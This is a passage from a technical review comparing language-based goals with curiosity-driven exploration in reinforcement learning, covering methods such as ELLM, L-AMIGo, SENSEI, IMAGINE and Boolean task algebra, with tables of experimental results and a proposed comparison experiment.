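Mu and colleagues trained each agent five times on 13 tasks, six in MiniGrid and seven in MiniHack, which is built on the dungeon game NetHack. The table gives the average task reward over the middle half of the runs, where 1 is the maximum:

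| Task | AMIGo | L-AMIGo | NovelD | L-NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key corridor, small | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Key corridor, large | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| River | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Wand of Death, medium | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Wand of Death, hard | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Quest, easy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four rooms with lava and monsters | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
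| All 13 tasks | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

Language raised the overall score by 47% for AMIGo and 85% for NovelD. It helped least on tasks that the original methods could already solve and on the four-room task, which no method solved. On the medium Wand of Death task, AMIGo was slightly more reliable than L-AMIGo.

In the hard version of that task, the agent has to find a wand, pick it up, choose to zap something, select the wand and aim it at a minotaur that is chasing it. A target square can express only the step of walking to the wand, so goals stated in language can cover more of the task. Larger mazes also favour language, because the number of squares grows with the maze while the number of messages stays about the same.

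Part of the advantage came from extra information, because only the language versions could read the messages in MiniGrid. When Mu and colleagues gave every MiniGrid agent the messages as input, the overall gains shrank to 23% for AMIGo and 46% for NovelD. L-AMIGo still learned faster or more steadily in MiniGrid, but its final score there was 0.90 against AMIGo's 0.88. Nearly all of L-NovelD's remaining lead in MiniGrid came from the large key corridor. The MiniHack results are better evidence because all the agents could read the messages from the start, and language still raised AMIGo's score from 0.53 to 0.81 and NovelD's from 0.31 to 0.65.

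### ELLM: asking a language model what to try

An untrained L-AMIGo agent has no reason to expect that a key opens a door. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, took such expectations from a language model. Their method, ELLM (Exploring with LLMs), repeats these steps:

1. **Describe.** A captioner puts the agent's surroundings, possessions and health into words.
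2. **Suggest.** A language model receives this description, a list of allowed verbs, two worked examples and the question "What do you do?" If the agent sees a tree and a cow, the model might suggest "chop tree" and "attack cow".
3. **Filter.** The system removes goals that the agent has already achieved in this episode.
4. **Act.** The agent takes an action, and a second captioner describes what happened.
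5. **Reward.** The system compares this caption with each suggestion and rewards the agent if any of them is similar enough.

Let c be the caption, g₁ to g_k the suggested goals, and E a network that turns a sentence into a vector. The similarity to the closest goal is

Δ = max over i of cos(E(c), E(g_i))

and the reward is Δ if Δ exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise. With T at 0.9, an agent whose caption scores 1.0 against "chop tree" and 0.3 against "attack cow" would receive a reward of 1.0. The filter then stops it from earning more by chopping trees for the rest of the episode. Without the filter, agents learned to repeat a few easy goals.

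Du and colleagues tested ELLM in the Minecraft-like game Crafter, with no task reward. Crafter normally has 17 actions, including a general "do" that means "eat" in front of a plant and "attack" in front of a zombie. To make exploration harder, they replaced "do" with verb-noun combinations, giving 260 actions, many of them absurd, such as "drink furnace".

ELLM's agent unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode. Agents rewarded for novelty, including one with random network distillation, averaged fewer than three. An agent that received exact rewards for every sensible goal averaged nine. ELLM's lead would probably be smaller in the original game, because common sense helps more with the larger set of actions used here, which lets agents try nonsensical things such as drinking a furnace.

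The agent then helped a new agent learn seven specific tasks by choosing half of its exploratory actions. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven, though results varied widely between tasks and runs. ELLM also needs good captions. A captioner trained partly on human descriptions often led to rewards for achievements the agent hadn't unlocked, and ELLM's performance dropped, although it still explored relatively well.

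About 65% of the language model's suggestions were sensible and possible. Another 14% did not fit the agent's situation, such as making a table without wood, 16% made little sense, and 5% were impossible in the game. The suggestions also never included making a wood pickaxe, which players need to mine stone. An agent that relies on these suggestions gets no reward for making the pickaxe, even by accident, whereas a novelty bonus would reward it the first time.

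Housekeep is a simulated robot environment where the agent tidies a room by moving five misplaced objects. The language model classified each place as right or wrong for each object. It correctly classified 88% to 94% of the wrong places in the four rooms tested. It correctly classified 86% and 88% of the right places in two rooms, but only 50% and 67% in the others. ELLM's agent put more objects where they belonged than the comparison agents in three of the four rooms, and did best in the two where the model's classifications were most accurate. Some of the model's mistakes were matters of taste, such as whether a vase belongs on the living room table.

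### Novelty seen through a pretrained model

A pretrained model can improve exploration without generating goals. In *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022) changed only how an agent measures novelty. One method they modified was Never Give Up, which stores a vector for each state in an episode and rewards the agent for reaching states whose vectors are far from the nearest stored ones.

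In the original method, the agent learns these vectors from how its actions change what it sees. Tam and colleagues instead took them from image encoders trained to match pictures with captions. Two views of the same bed can differ in almost every pixel, but people would describe them in much the same way, so their vectors are close together. The agent therefore gets little reward for circling the bed and more for finding the bathtub. It should also get little reward for watching a noisy television, since people would describe the static in the same words whatever the pattern.

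In a simulated house, language-based vectors improved learning efficiency by 50% to 70% on lifting and placing objects and by 18% to 38% on finding them. In a simulated city, an agent whose only task was to explore covered twice the area with the image encoder and up to three times the area with captions written by the simulator. The policy never received the captions or the pretrained vectors as input, so the gains came from the exploration reward alone. *Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar result in grid worlds, where novelty measured with such an encoder worked better than RIDE, an older curiosity method.

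### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments mostly confirm that language models help agents explore, but few of them compare language-defined goals directly with curiosity. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, come closest, although their agent has an interest reward instead of goals. They showed GPT-4 pairs of images from an environment and asked which was more interesting. A network learned from the answers to score any image, and the agent's reward combines this score with a curiosity signal:

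r = r_interest + β · r_disagreement

The curiosity signal, r_disagreement, measures how much several predictors disagree about what will happen next. The weight β rises once the agent reaches a state that scores high on interest. The agent therefore goes to something interesting, such as a key, and then tries new actions there.

In two MiniHack tasks, SENSEI picked up keys, opened locked doors and completed the task more often than Plan2Explore, which uses disagreement alone. At a simulated desk, a robot arm handled most objects more often when driven by SENSEI than by Plan2Explore or random network distillation. Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm, and random network distillation mostly moved it around the middle of the desk and hit buttons. However, SENSEI's images came from an earlier Plan2Explore run as long as SENSEI's own exploration, so SENSEI used about twice as much experience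 in total.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, returned to goals in words. In their method, SGRL, a language model writes a program that reads a description of the scene and outputs three goals with priorities. The model also identifies which actions suit each goal, and the agent mostly avoids the others. The researchers compared SGRL with ELLM, with AdaRefiner, which uses feedback from the agent to improve its prompts, and with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The agents played a faster version of Crafter for 5 million steps and received the game's rewards:

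| Method | Score | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24.8% | 13,530 |
| ELLM | 28.4% | 90 |
| AdaRefiner | 28.5% | 30 |
| SGRL | 33.8% | 1,850 |

SGRL was the only method to collect a diamond, the game's hardest achievement. ELLM's lead over PPO was smaller than the spread in PPO's results. At these speeds, 5 million steps take PPO about 6 minutes, SGRL 45 minutes and ELLM 15 hours, even though the researchers limited ELLM to one query every 200 steps. Language therefore has a clearer advantage per step than per hour, and efficiency per step matters more for a real robot than for a fast simulator. The comparison also leaves out agents with a novelty bonus, so it can't show that language goals beat curiosity.

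*Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025) has a similar limit. Adding a language model's planning hints to the agent's input raised success on the hardest task from 17.2% to 29.5%, but the baseline agent had no hints.

Ordinary novelty bonuses can hurt performance when the agent is a language model. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) trains agents to state a strategy in words before they act. On coding problems, a version of random network distillation that rewards unusual outputs did worse than the standard training algorithm with no bonus. Agents trained with the strategy method solved problems that the original model couldn't. Asking for a strategy improved the other methods only slightly, so the gain depended on how training used the strategies.

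*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, suggests why novelty bonuses can fail here. Some bonuses reward surprising words even when they don't reflect useful exploration, so a model can raise its score by writing incoherent text. This resembles the noisy TV problem, except that the agent produces the noise itself.

Curiosity can still help such agents if it concerns the world and not just their wording. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) gives a curiosity reward to agents that process images and text, in navigation tasks and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The method worked best with a curiosity weight of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.5, the reward distracted the agents from the task.

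### Three explanations of the gains

Language might help exploration because it groups states in useful ways, because a pretrained model supplies common sense, or because the captions and prompts leak knowledge of the task. The experiments include controls that partly distinguish between these explanations.

Tam and colleagues trained an agent to predict captions and rewarded it when its predictions were poor. They also shuffled the captions so that each was about as common as before but went with scenes that looked alike rather than scenes that meant the same thing. The agent with shuffled captions still learned to lift objects faster than one using ordinary random network distillation, but it failed at placing and finding them. So having fewer categories helped with the easy task, but the harder tasks needed meaningful categories. Vectors from a network trained only to classify objects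 also helped with lifting and placing but made finding objects harder, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the gains.

Mu and colleagues replaced each message with an arbitrary number, so that "go to the red door" and "go to the blue door" no longer had anything in common. L-NovelD did about as well as before, which suggests that it mainly needed the grouping. Mu and colleagues draw the same conclusion about L-AMIGo, but its score fell by 0.20, to about 0.64, close to the 0.57 of AMIGo without language. Most of L-AMIGo's gain therefore seems to have come from the relations between sentences.

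Language goals alone weren't enough when most of them defied common sense. ELLM's Novelty baseline rewards an agent for achieving each expressible goal, sensible or not, once per episode. It detects success exactly, an advantage over ELLM's caption matching, but it still unlocked fewer than three achievements. In Housekeep, the corresponding baseline rewards every new act of picking up or placing an object, and ELLM beat it in most rooms.

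L-AMIGo and L-NovelD improved exploration without a pretrained model's common sense. They probably didn't need it because MiniHack's messages report events that the game's designers thought worth mentioning, whereas the modified Crafter counts nonsensical actions, such as drinking a furnace, as outcomes like any other.

A designer's choice of messages can guide the agent by leaking knowledge about the task. In the River task, the agent must push boulders into the water to make a bridge, and the game then displays "now you can cross it!" L-AMIGo can't interpret this sentence at first, but the message still marks the event that matters. Messages alone don't solve the tasks, though. Agents that received a fixed reward for every message did worse than agents with no exploration reward, because they kept triggering easy messages, such as the one for walking into a wall.

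Prompts can leak more. The two examples in ELLM's prompt contained 6 of the 10 sensible actions that later earned the agent rewards. Du and colleagues tried another prompt with only two example goals, and the agent explored about as well. But in the new prompt they also told the model that the game was like Minecraft and to use its knowledge of Minecraft. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) uses a NetHack prompt that gives killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs as ways to raise the score. SGRL prompts the model for a plan of which tools to craft and a record of achievements.

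To test how much their own description of the desk mattered, Sancaktar and colleagues had GPT-4 look at a picture and describe what would be interesting instead. The robot handled objects about as often as before. However, they had selected the image pairs for the desk using a handwritten definition of interesting behaviour, so some of their knowledge may have remained. Tam and colleagues' image encoders are stronger evidence against leakage, because the encoders use no captions from the environment and still worked about as well in the house as the versions that did.

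Useful grouping has the best support, since its benefit remains under controls in several environments. Common sense matters most when an agent could pursue many pointless goals. Leakage can't explain all the results, but it's hard to say how much it contributes to those in Crafter, where a language model can draw on what people have written about Minecraft.

### Where curiosity needs no words

Stating goals in language helps little when success depends on differences that people rarely put into words, such as how far to turn a wrist while loosening a grip. Du and colleagues say ELLM is less useful for fine manipulation. In *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model therefore suggests what the robot should do and how it might approach an object, where its advice is more reliable, and reinforcement learning refines the movements.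 Researchers still develop novelty rewards for robots that already use language. *Venture* (2026) proposes one for policies that turn images and instructions into movements, but has tested it only in simulation.

Language-model guidance wasn't always necessary, even at the simulated desk, where Plan2Explore often fully opened the sliding cabinet just by stretching the arm. An agent in a small world may also find everything that matters without help from language, as AMIGo and NovelD did in the small key corridor.

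Pretrained models can also work poorly in worlds that look unfamiliar to them. Tam and colleagues expected their encoders to need further training for Atari games, which don't look much like photographs. Random network distillation needs no such training, and it did well on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* without language. In MiniHack, GPT-4 sometimes mistook the entrance stairs for the exit and refused to judge some images, possibly because the character's horned helmet looked demonic. Sancaktar and colleagues had to replace the character with a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt.

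Curiosity is also useful alongside language. L-NovelD did worse when Mu and colleagues removed its bonus for new states, and Du and colleagues suggest adding a novelty reward to ELLM to make up for goals the language model misses. When Sancaktar and colleagues removed curiosity from SENSEI, the agent often carried the key to the chest and then stayed beside it. Standing there with the key earned a high interest score, and opening the chest would have ended the episode.

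## Which goals generalise better to new tasks?

An agent that explores widely may still fail at a task it hasn't practised. Whether language or curiosity helps depends on what is new about the task. Researchers use "generalisation" for at least four different tests.

### Four tests of generalisation

Suppose an agent in a two-dimensional world has learned to grasp a red cat, grasp a blue door and move to several marked positions.

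| Test | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal in a new situation | The scene | Grasp a red cat that sits somewhere else, among other objects |
| New goal of a known kind | A value within a familiar range | Move to a position between two practised ones |
| New combination of known parts | The combination | Grasp a blue cat |
| Faster learning of a later task | The task itself, which the agent may now practise | Learn to sort objects in fewer attempts than an untrained agent |

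The agent gets no further practice in tests of new situations, new goals and new combinations, so researchers call the results zero-shot. Tests of later learning measure how much practice the agent needs. In one such test, ELLM's agent helped a new agent learn seven tasks in Crafter. MAGELLAN's predictions on unseen goals don't belong to any of these four kinds of test, because they forecast the agent's success without showing that it can do anything new. A low score on any of these tests could mean that the agent is incompetent or that it is competently pursuing a different goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

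Coordinates work well for new goals of a known kind, because nearby numbers represent nearby places. Words such as "cat" and "door" have no values between them, but the same words recur in many sentences, so language should help most with new combinations of familiar words. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, still lists this ability, called compositional generalisation, as an open challenge for agents that follow verbal goals.

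### IMAGINE and the goals its partner never mentioned

IMAGINE, the agent that invents goals by swapping words in sentences it has learned, provides the most detailed test of whether invented language goals help with new combinations. In its world, Playground, a small grammar built on the verbs "go", "grasp" and "grow" describes 256 achievable goals, 64 of which the researchers held back for testing.

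Before each attempt, the agent's simulated partner, a program, arranges the scene to suit the goal the agent has chosen. If the goal is to grow a red cat, the program puts in a red cat and some food or water, and picks the third object at random. After the attempt, it describes everything notable in the final state without using any held-out sentences.

Applied to all the training sentences, the agent's word-swapping rule produces 136 new ones, including 56 of the 64 held-out goals. The other 80 are nonsense, such as "go bottom top", or impossible, such as "grow red lamp". The 8 held-out goals that the rule misses all contain "flower", a word the partner never says.

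The agent uses its success classifier to reward itself for invented goals, so the classifier has to judge sentences that the partner never used. A separate test measured the classifier's F1 score, which is lowered by both false successes and missed ones and has a maximum of 1. The score was 0.98 on training sentences and 0.64 on held-out ones, so the rewards for invented goals were informative but far from reliable.

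*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* reports these average success rates over ten runs:

| Policy | Held-out goals, with invention | Held-out goals, without invention |
|---|---|---|
| Processes each object with the same network | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Processes the whole scene at once | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Inventing goals raised the success of the object-based policy by half but did not help the flat policy, which takes the whole scene as a single input. Both policies had the same sentences, partner and invention rule, so inventing goals helped only when the network could reuse what it had learned about one object for another.

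The flat policy also did poorly on goals it had practised, achieving 40% of them in new scenes, compared with 95% for the object-based policy. Its low score on held-out goals is therefore partly due to a failure to learn the original skills, and the experiment can't separate this from a failure to combine them.

### What the average hides

The 64 held-out goals test five different abilities, and the object-based policy did well on three of them before it invented any goals.

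| What was new | Example | Number of goals | Success without invented goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colour paired with an object | "Grasp red tree" | 4 | Excellent |
| An action paired with a category | "Grasp any animal" | 4 | Excellent |
| An action paired with an object | "Grasp any fly" | 4 | Excellent |
| An action that works differently | "Grow any plant" | 44 | About half at best |
| A word never heard | "Grasp any flower" | 8 | Poor |

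More than two thirds of the held-out goals concern growing plants, so the average mostly measures that skill. An agent that achieved all 12 goals in the three easy groups, half the plant goals and no flower goals would average 34/64, or 0.53, close to the 0.51 that the researchers measured without invention. To reach 0.76 with the other groups unchanged, the agent would have to achieve about 83% of the plant goals.

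The agent's success rate on these goals started at 0.51 because it brought plants food as often as water. Its classifier's rewards then shifted it towards water, and the rate rose to 0.76. This shows that an agent can correct a new skill by practising it with its own rewards. The agent hardly needed invented goals to handle ordinary new combinations, such as a red tree.

Practising some invented goals also helped with similar ones. When the researchers let agents keep only half of the sentences they would have invented, the agents did about equally well on the plant goals they had practised and the ones they hadn't, so an agent that learns to water a cactus apparently doesn't need to practise separately with a rose.

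### When invented goals stop helping

The agent gains from invented goals even though fewer than half of them are possible. A version that practised only achievable held-out goals did no better on average. But when the researchers added one random string of words for each invented sentence outside the held-out set, the agent no longer did significantly better than one that invented nothing. It could still practise the same useful goals, but they now made up less than a third of its inventions.

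The likely reason is that an attempt at a goal like "grasp red blue thing" takes the place of practice at one like watering a cactus, though it might still lead the agent to touch something interesting. The extra goals kept the agent interacting with objects, and in this variant exploration still improved on the held-out interactions. Generalisation did not improve, so more varied behaviour isn't enough to produce skill at new goals.

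The partner's descriptions also mattered, but the agent didn't need them throughout training. Agents that invented goals and heard the partner only during the first 10% of their attempts did better on held-out goals than agents that always had the partner but invented nothing. When the same amount of feedback was spread across training, the agents that invented goals only matched the ones that didn't. Early descriptions give an agent its vocabulary, and it can then practise with its own classifier.

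### Text goals in a harder world

Playground has a few hundred sentences. *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) tests such agents where the number of possible descriptions is much larger. It uses the kitchen of ScienceWorld, a text game with simple physics, in which an agent may have 800 or more valid commands at each step. A goal is a phrase such as "a substance called water", and the agent succeeds if the phrase appears in the description of the room. Of the 14 goals of interest, the hard ones involve freezing or boiling water, which the agent first has to obtain.

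As in Playground, a simulated partner lists goals that the agent has achieved, and the agent then chooses its own goals from those it has discovered. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over ten runs:

| Agent | All goals | Hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses goals at random | 71.9 | 50.5 |
| Also explores further after each goal | 77.8 | 55.5 |
| Also prefers goals it achieves about half the time | 87.3 | 76.4 |
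| Receives goals from outside, with 100 impossible ones added | 67.7 | 42.0 |
| Receives goals from outside, with no list of what it achieved | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Chooses goals at random, and the partner lists everything | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The best agent beat the basic one by 15.4 points, but about 6 points came from exploring further, either with random commands or by starting on another goal. Choosing goals of intermediate difficulty added the other 9.5. On the hard goals alone, it added 21 points, but results there varied greatly, so the exact size of that gain is uncertain.

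A partner that described everything was useful in Playground but very harmful in ScienceWorld. There, the agent discovered about 50,000 goals, many of them trivial facts about containers inside other containers, and almost never practised the important ones. Adding 100 impossible goals did much less harm, because the attempts still led to varied behaviour and the partner credited the agent with any useful goals it reached along the way.

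This result comes from a different test than IMAGINE's, which may be why it seems to conflict with IMAGINE's result for nonsense goals. Teodorescu and colleagues measured success on goals that the partner described, in a kitchen that never changed, and they leave generalisation for future work. In IMAGINE, nonsense goals also left exploration intact, but they removed the advantage on goals the partner never described. The ScienceWorld scores show which agents learn more with text goals, but not whether those agents would cope with a different kitchen.

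### The missing rival

Neither experiment included an agent with non-linguistic goals. IMAGINE's researchers decided that it would be unfair to compare it with agents such as RIG and Skew-Fit, which take a complete state as their goal. Playground creates a new scene for each attempt, and if the scene contains three red cats, an agent can't reach a state that contains a dog and a lion. A state goal would also fix the position and size of every object, which a sentence leaves open.

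Later work supports the objection to state goals. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) calls them "meaningless" in Craftax, a fast version of Crafter, because the game generates a new world for each episode and the agent never sees the same observation twice. Its agents instead pursue abstract goals, each of which many states can satisfy. There are 512 of these goals in the full game and 136 in a simpler one.

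But an abstract goal doesn't have to be a sentence. DECSTR's goals were sets of yes-or-no facts about blocks, and an agent in Playground could use facts such as "the hand holds an object" and "that object is blue". Such an agent would be a fair comparison for IMAGINE. Without that comparison, IMAGINE shows that inventing goals improves an agent that already uses language, but not that the agent needs language to benefit.

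### Goals as points in a space

The case for non-linguistic goals begins with a 2015 design that let one network generalise across goals as well as states. A value function estimates how much reward an agent will collect from state s onwards, and a separate value function for each goal can't say anything about a goal it wasn't trained on. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, made the goal g a second input. In their main version, one network turns the state into a vector φ(s), another turns the goal into a vector ψ(g), and the estimate is the product of the two:

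V(s, g) = φ(s) · ψ(g)

If φ(s) is (0.8, 0.2) and ψ(g) is (0.5, 1.0), the estimated value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.6. A goal close to g should get a similar vector and therefore a similar value, even if the agent has never pursued it.

Training can start from a large table of known values, with a row for each state and a column for each goal. An algorithm finds a short vector for each row and column so that the products of these vectors reproduce the table. The two networks then learn to produce the vectors from descriptions of the states and goals. This method was about ten times faster than training the networks on the values directly.

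The researchers tested the design on small grid worlds, with the correct values supplied. In a room with deadly lava, they trained the networks on a random half of the possible target positions, and the agent could make useful progress towards the rest. When they trained it only on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, it did much worse on goals in the fourth, scoring 24% on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the best possible. The networks had seen states in the fourth room, but not as goals.

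So the design generalises far better to goals scattered among its training goals than to goals in a new region. It also makes later training more efficient. In a three-room world, networks already trained on one set of goals performed well on new goals with about 1,000 samples, while networks starting from scratch needed 100,000.

The method also worked from screen images in the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, where each goal was to eat the pellet at a given position. After training on 29 pellets, the networks produced sensible value maps for 5 others that Schaul and colleagues checked, though the researchers give no score for the resulting play. All these goals are positions or states, so an agent can go somewhere new but cannot combine "blue" with "cat" to form a new goal.

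### Logic without sentences

Logical operators can combine goals without using language. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) defines AND, OR and NOT on value functions, so an agent trained on a few tasks can carry out combinations of them with no further learning.

Ordinary value functions don't contain enough information to combine learned tasks. Suppose an agent is in the top right room of a house with four rooms. It has learned one task, visiting either top room, and another, visiting either left room. Now it has to do both at once, which is only possible in the top left room. According to its value function for "top", the best action is to stay where it is, because it is already in a top room, and the function contains no information about getting to the top left room.

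An extended value function keeps a separate value for every place where the agent might finish. Let Q be that value for one task, and let Q_all and Q_none be the values for a task in which every room counts and one in which none does. For two tasks A and B, the operators are:

- A AND B: min(Q_A, Q_B)
- A OR B: max(Q_A, Q_B)
- NOT A: (Q_all + Q_none) − Q_A

Suppose the agent earns 2 points for finishing in a room that counts and loses 0.1 for each step. The neighbouring rooms are 8 steps away and the bottom left room is 16. Its values are then:

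| Final room | Top | Left | Top AND left | Top OR left | NOT top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1.2 | 1.2 | **1.2** | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Top right | **2.0** | 0 | 0 | **2.0** | 0 |
| Bottom left | −1.6 | 0.4 | −1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bottom right | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | **1.2** |

The agent heads for the room with the highest value in the relevant column, shown in bold for "top" and the combined tasks. For "top AND left", it goes to the top left room, although neither original task would have sent it there from its current position if the other room had been closer.

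With K base tasks, an agent can solve up to 2^(2^K) combinations, so two tasks give 16 and three give 256. In a version of the house with 40 possible goals, the method needed 7 base tasks, while an earlier method that could only join tasks with OR needed 40. In a video game with images as input, an agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could also collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both.

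These proofs assume that the tasks share the same world and differ only in which final states they reward, and that actions have predictable results. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that breaking these assumptions made little difference in their experiments. But Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, give a case with random outcomes where it could matter a great deal. The best behaviour there may require a different policy for each set of goals, and the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of goals. For instance, if a robot on ice might slide into either of two rooms, its best direction depends on whether both rooms count as goals.

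The same paper shows that most of the base tasks are unnecessary when outcomes are predictable. Every number in the table above is the value of reaching either a room that counts or one that doesn't. An agent that has learned Q_all and Q_none can therefore apply AND, OR and NOT to the list of rooms and look up the values it needs. Learning more base tasks didn't improve performance in any of the paper's experiments.

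As this simplification shows, the agent has already learned how to reach every room, and the algebra generalises by determining which rooms it should prefer. The agent can find a blue square because it has already collected one in training. IMAGINE's plant goals required behaviour that its agent hadn't learned, and combining earlier values wouldn't have supplied it. AND also requires a single outcome to satisfy both descriptions, so it can't express "collect something blue, then collect a square".

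Goals can also be expressed as facts about objects instead of sentences. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) represents a goal as a set of logical statements, such as "block A is on block B" and "block B is on block C". When an attempt fails, hindsight relabelling can replace the goal with just the statements that came true. It can also replace the names with variables, giving a goal such as "some block is on another". With either change, agents learned policies that worked across large planning problems, because the easier goals formed a curriculum leading to the full ones. Agents can recombine the parts of these goals, as IMAGINE did with words.

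### What curiosity leaves for later tasks

An agent may benefit from curiosity even if it never represents a goal, because the experience it collects can prepare it for later tasks. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, carried out the broadest test of this idea, with 24 intrinsic rewards and no language. They sorted the rewards into three families:

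- **Curiosity (9 rewards):** surprise, uncertainty or improvement in the agent's predictions, as in random network distillation
- **Entropy (4):** visits to rarely seen states
- **Competency (11):** control over outcomes, including DIAYN's reward for skills that an observer network can tell apart

Every agent used the same basic design. It explored while learning a world model, a network that predicts what its actions will lead to, without using the task reward. To measure zero-shot control, the researchers then had a new policy practise the task inside the world model, without acting in the real environment. They also let new policies practise in the real environment to measure how quickly they learned. They repeated the main tests with three ways of training the world model.

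The new policy was "zero-shot" in a qualified sense. It had information about the task because a separate network had learned to predict the task reward from the agent's experience, although the agent hadn't collected that experience for the task.

On 25 simulated movement tasks where agents read the body's state directly, many matched an agent that had trained on the task reward from the start. In Craftax, where the agent sees images and has to gather materials before it can make tools, the best result was 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task reward. A curious agent can apparently learn how a body moves without knowing which movement it will need, but preparing for long chains of crafting steps is much harder.

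Practice in Craftax produced the clearest benefit. Never Give Up is a method that combines novelty within an episode with novelty over the agent's lifetime. After 500,000 steps, an agent whose world model came from Never Give Up scored 15.8, while an agent starting from scratch scored 5.9. The agent starting from scratch would have needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8.

That comparison leaves out the 5 million steps of curious exploration that came first. For a single task, exploring and then practising takes 5.5 million steps, which is more than the 3.1 million needed from scratch. If the same world model helped as much with a second task, the two tasks together would take 6 million steps with exploration and 6.2 million from scratch.

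To compare the families, Keller and colleagues ranked the 24 rewards on six tests, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. The top four curiosity rewards averaged 83, the four entropy rewards 65, and the top four competency rewards 53. This method favours the larger families, because taking the best four of nine leaves out the five weakest, while all four entropy rewards count.

Individual results are closer than these ranks suggest. The next table shows how much exploration improved scores after later practice, averaged over nine settings, as a percentage of the score of an agent trained fully on the task:

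| Reward for exploration | Family | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL (distance from typical past observations) | Entropy | 25.8 |
| Never Give Up | Curiosity | 23.8 |
| Random network distillation | Curiosity | 20.1 |
| Disagreement among predictors | Curiosity | 19.8 |
| Simple prediction error | Curiosity | 17.7 |
| Prediction error in learned features | Curiosity | 12.8 |
| APT (distance from similar past observations) | Entropy | −1.7 |

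The entropy family contains both the best and the worst method in this table. Curiosity was the most dependable family, but Proto-RL did slightly better on average. The researchers had to adapt each method to the shared design, sometimes substantially, so the ranking applies to their versions rather than the originals.

The study put competency methods at a particular disadvantage because it discarded the skills they learned. DIAYN, for example, learns skills that an agent could use as steps in a later task. The study kept only the world model and the stored experience, so that it could compare all 24 rewards in the same way. Its results therefore give little reason to doubt that learned skills are useful. The study also did not include an agent that chooses explicit goals by its learning progress, such as DECSTR.

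The study also shows why a single score for generalisation can be misleading. In Craftax, training a new policy for longer inside the world model improved its zero-shot score up to a point, but made it worse at learning from real experience afterwards. A designer who used only the zero-shot score would have chosen the wrong amount of training for an agent that was going to learn from real experience.

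### Direct comparisons of language and other goals

No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 trains otherwise identical agents with language and non-language goals and then compares them on held-out tasks, though a few come close.

Carta and colleagues tested whether agents in Crafter could still pursue a goal after it was rephrased with synonyms. HERAKLES, which uses a language model, kept a high score. POAD, another language-model agent, did better on the rephrased goals than FuN, which stores a fixed vector for each goal, even though FuN was better overall. The researchers attribute this to POAD's language model, but the agents differ in much more than how they represent goals. The test also poses a difficulty that language itself creates, since an agent that receives coordinates never has to recognise synonyms.

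*GIFT* (2026) adds generated pictures of the desired result to a robot policy that already follows instructions. The policy did better with both than with instructions alone, but with pictures alone its success fell to 0% on both grasping and stacking. The policy had learned from instructions before it received any goal images, so these results don't fairly compare images with words. They do show that a policy built around language can't simply switch to pictures. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* suggests why adding pictures might help, since a goal image can show physical details that are hard to put into words.

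A decisive experiment would give several agents the same goals in different forms. For "grasp blue cat", they might be:

| Form of the goal | Example | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "Grasp blue cat" | Words |
| Set of facts | The hand holds X, X is blue, X is a cat | Recombinable parts without words |
| Arbitrary code | Goal 57 | Abstraction without recombinable parts |
| Image | A picture of the hand holding a blue cat | A complete visual example |

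The agents would need the same policy network, the same amount of experience and equivalent feedback. If a partner tells one agent "you grasp blue cat", the agent that uses facts should receive those three facts. An exact program should judge success for every agent, so that a poor reward function can't be mistaken for a poor way of representing goals. Half the agents of each type should choose their practice goals by learning progress and half at random, which would separate the effect of curiosity from that of language.

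The researchers would then run all four tests of generalisation. The held-out tasks should include exact positions as well as new combinations of colours, objects and actions, because a test made only of sentences would favour agents trained on sentences. Some language agents should learn their words from scratch and others should start from a pretrained model, because the pretrained model's training text may already describe the supposedly new tasks.

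If sentences and sets of facts did equally well on new combinations, and both beat arbitrary codes, the benefit would come from goals having reusable parts. If sentences learned from scratch beat sets of facts, words would be providing a further benefit. If an advantage appeared only with the pretrained model, that would suggest it came from knowledge in the model's training text, such as the fact that plants need water.

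## What goals do language-model agents choose when left to themselves?

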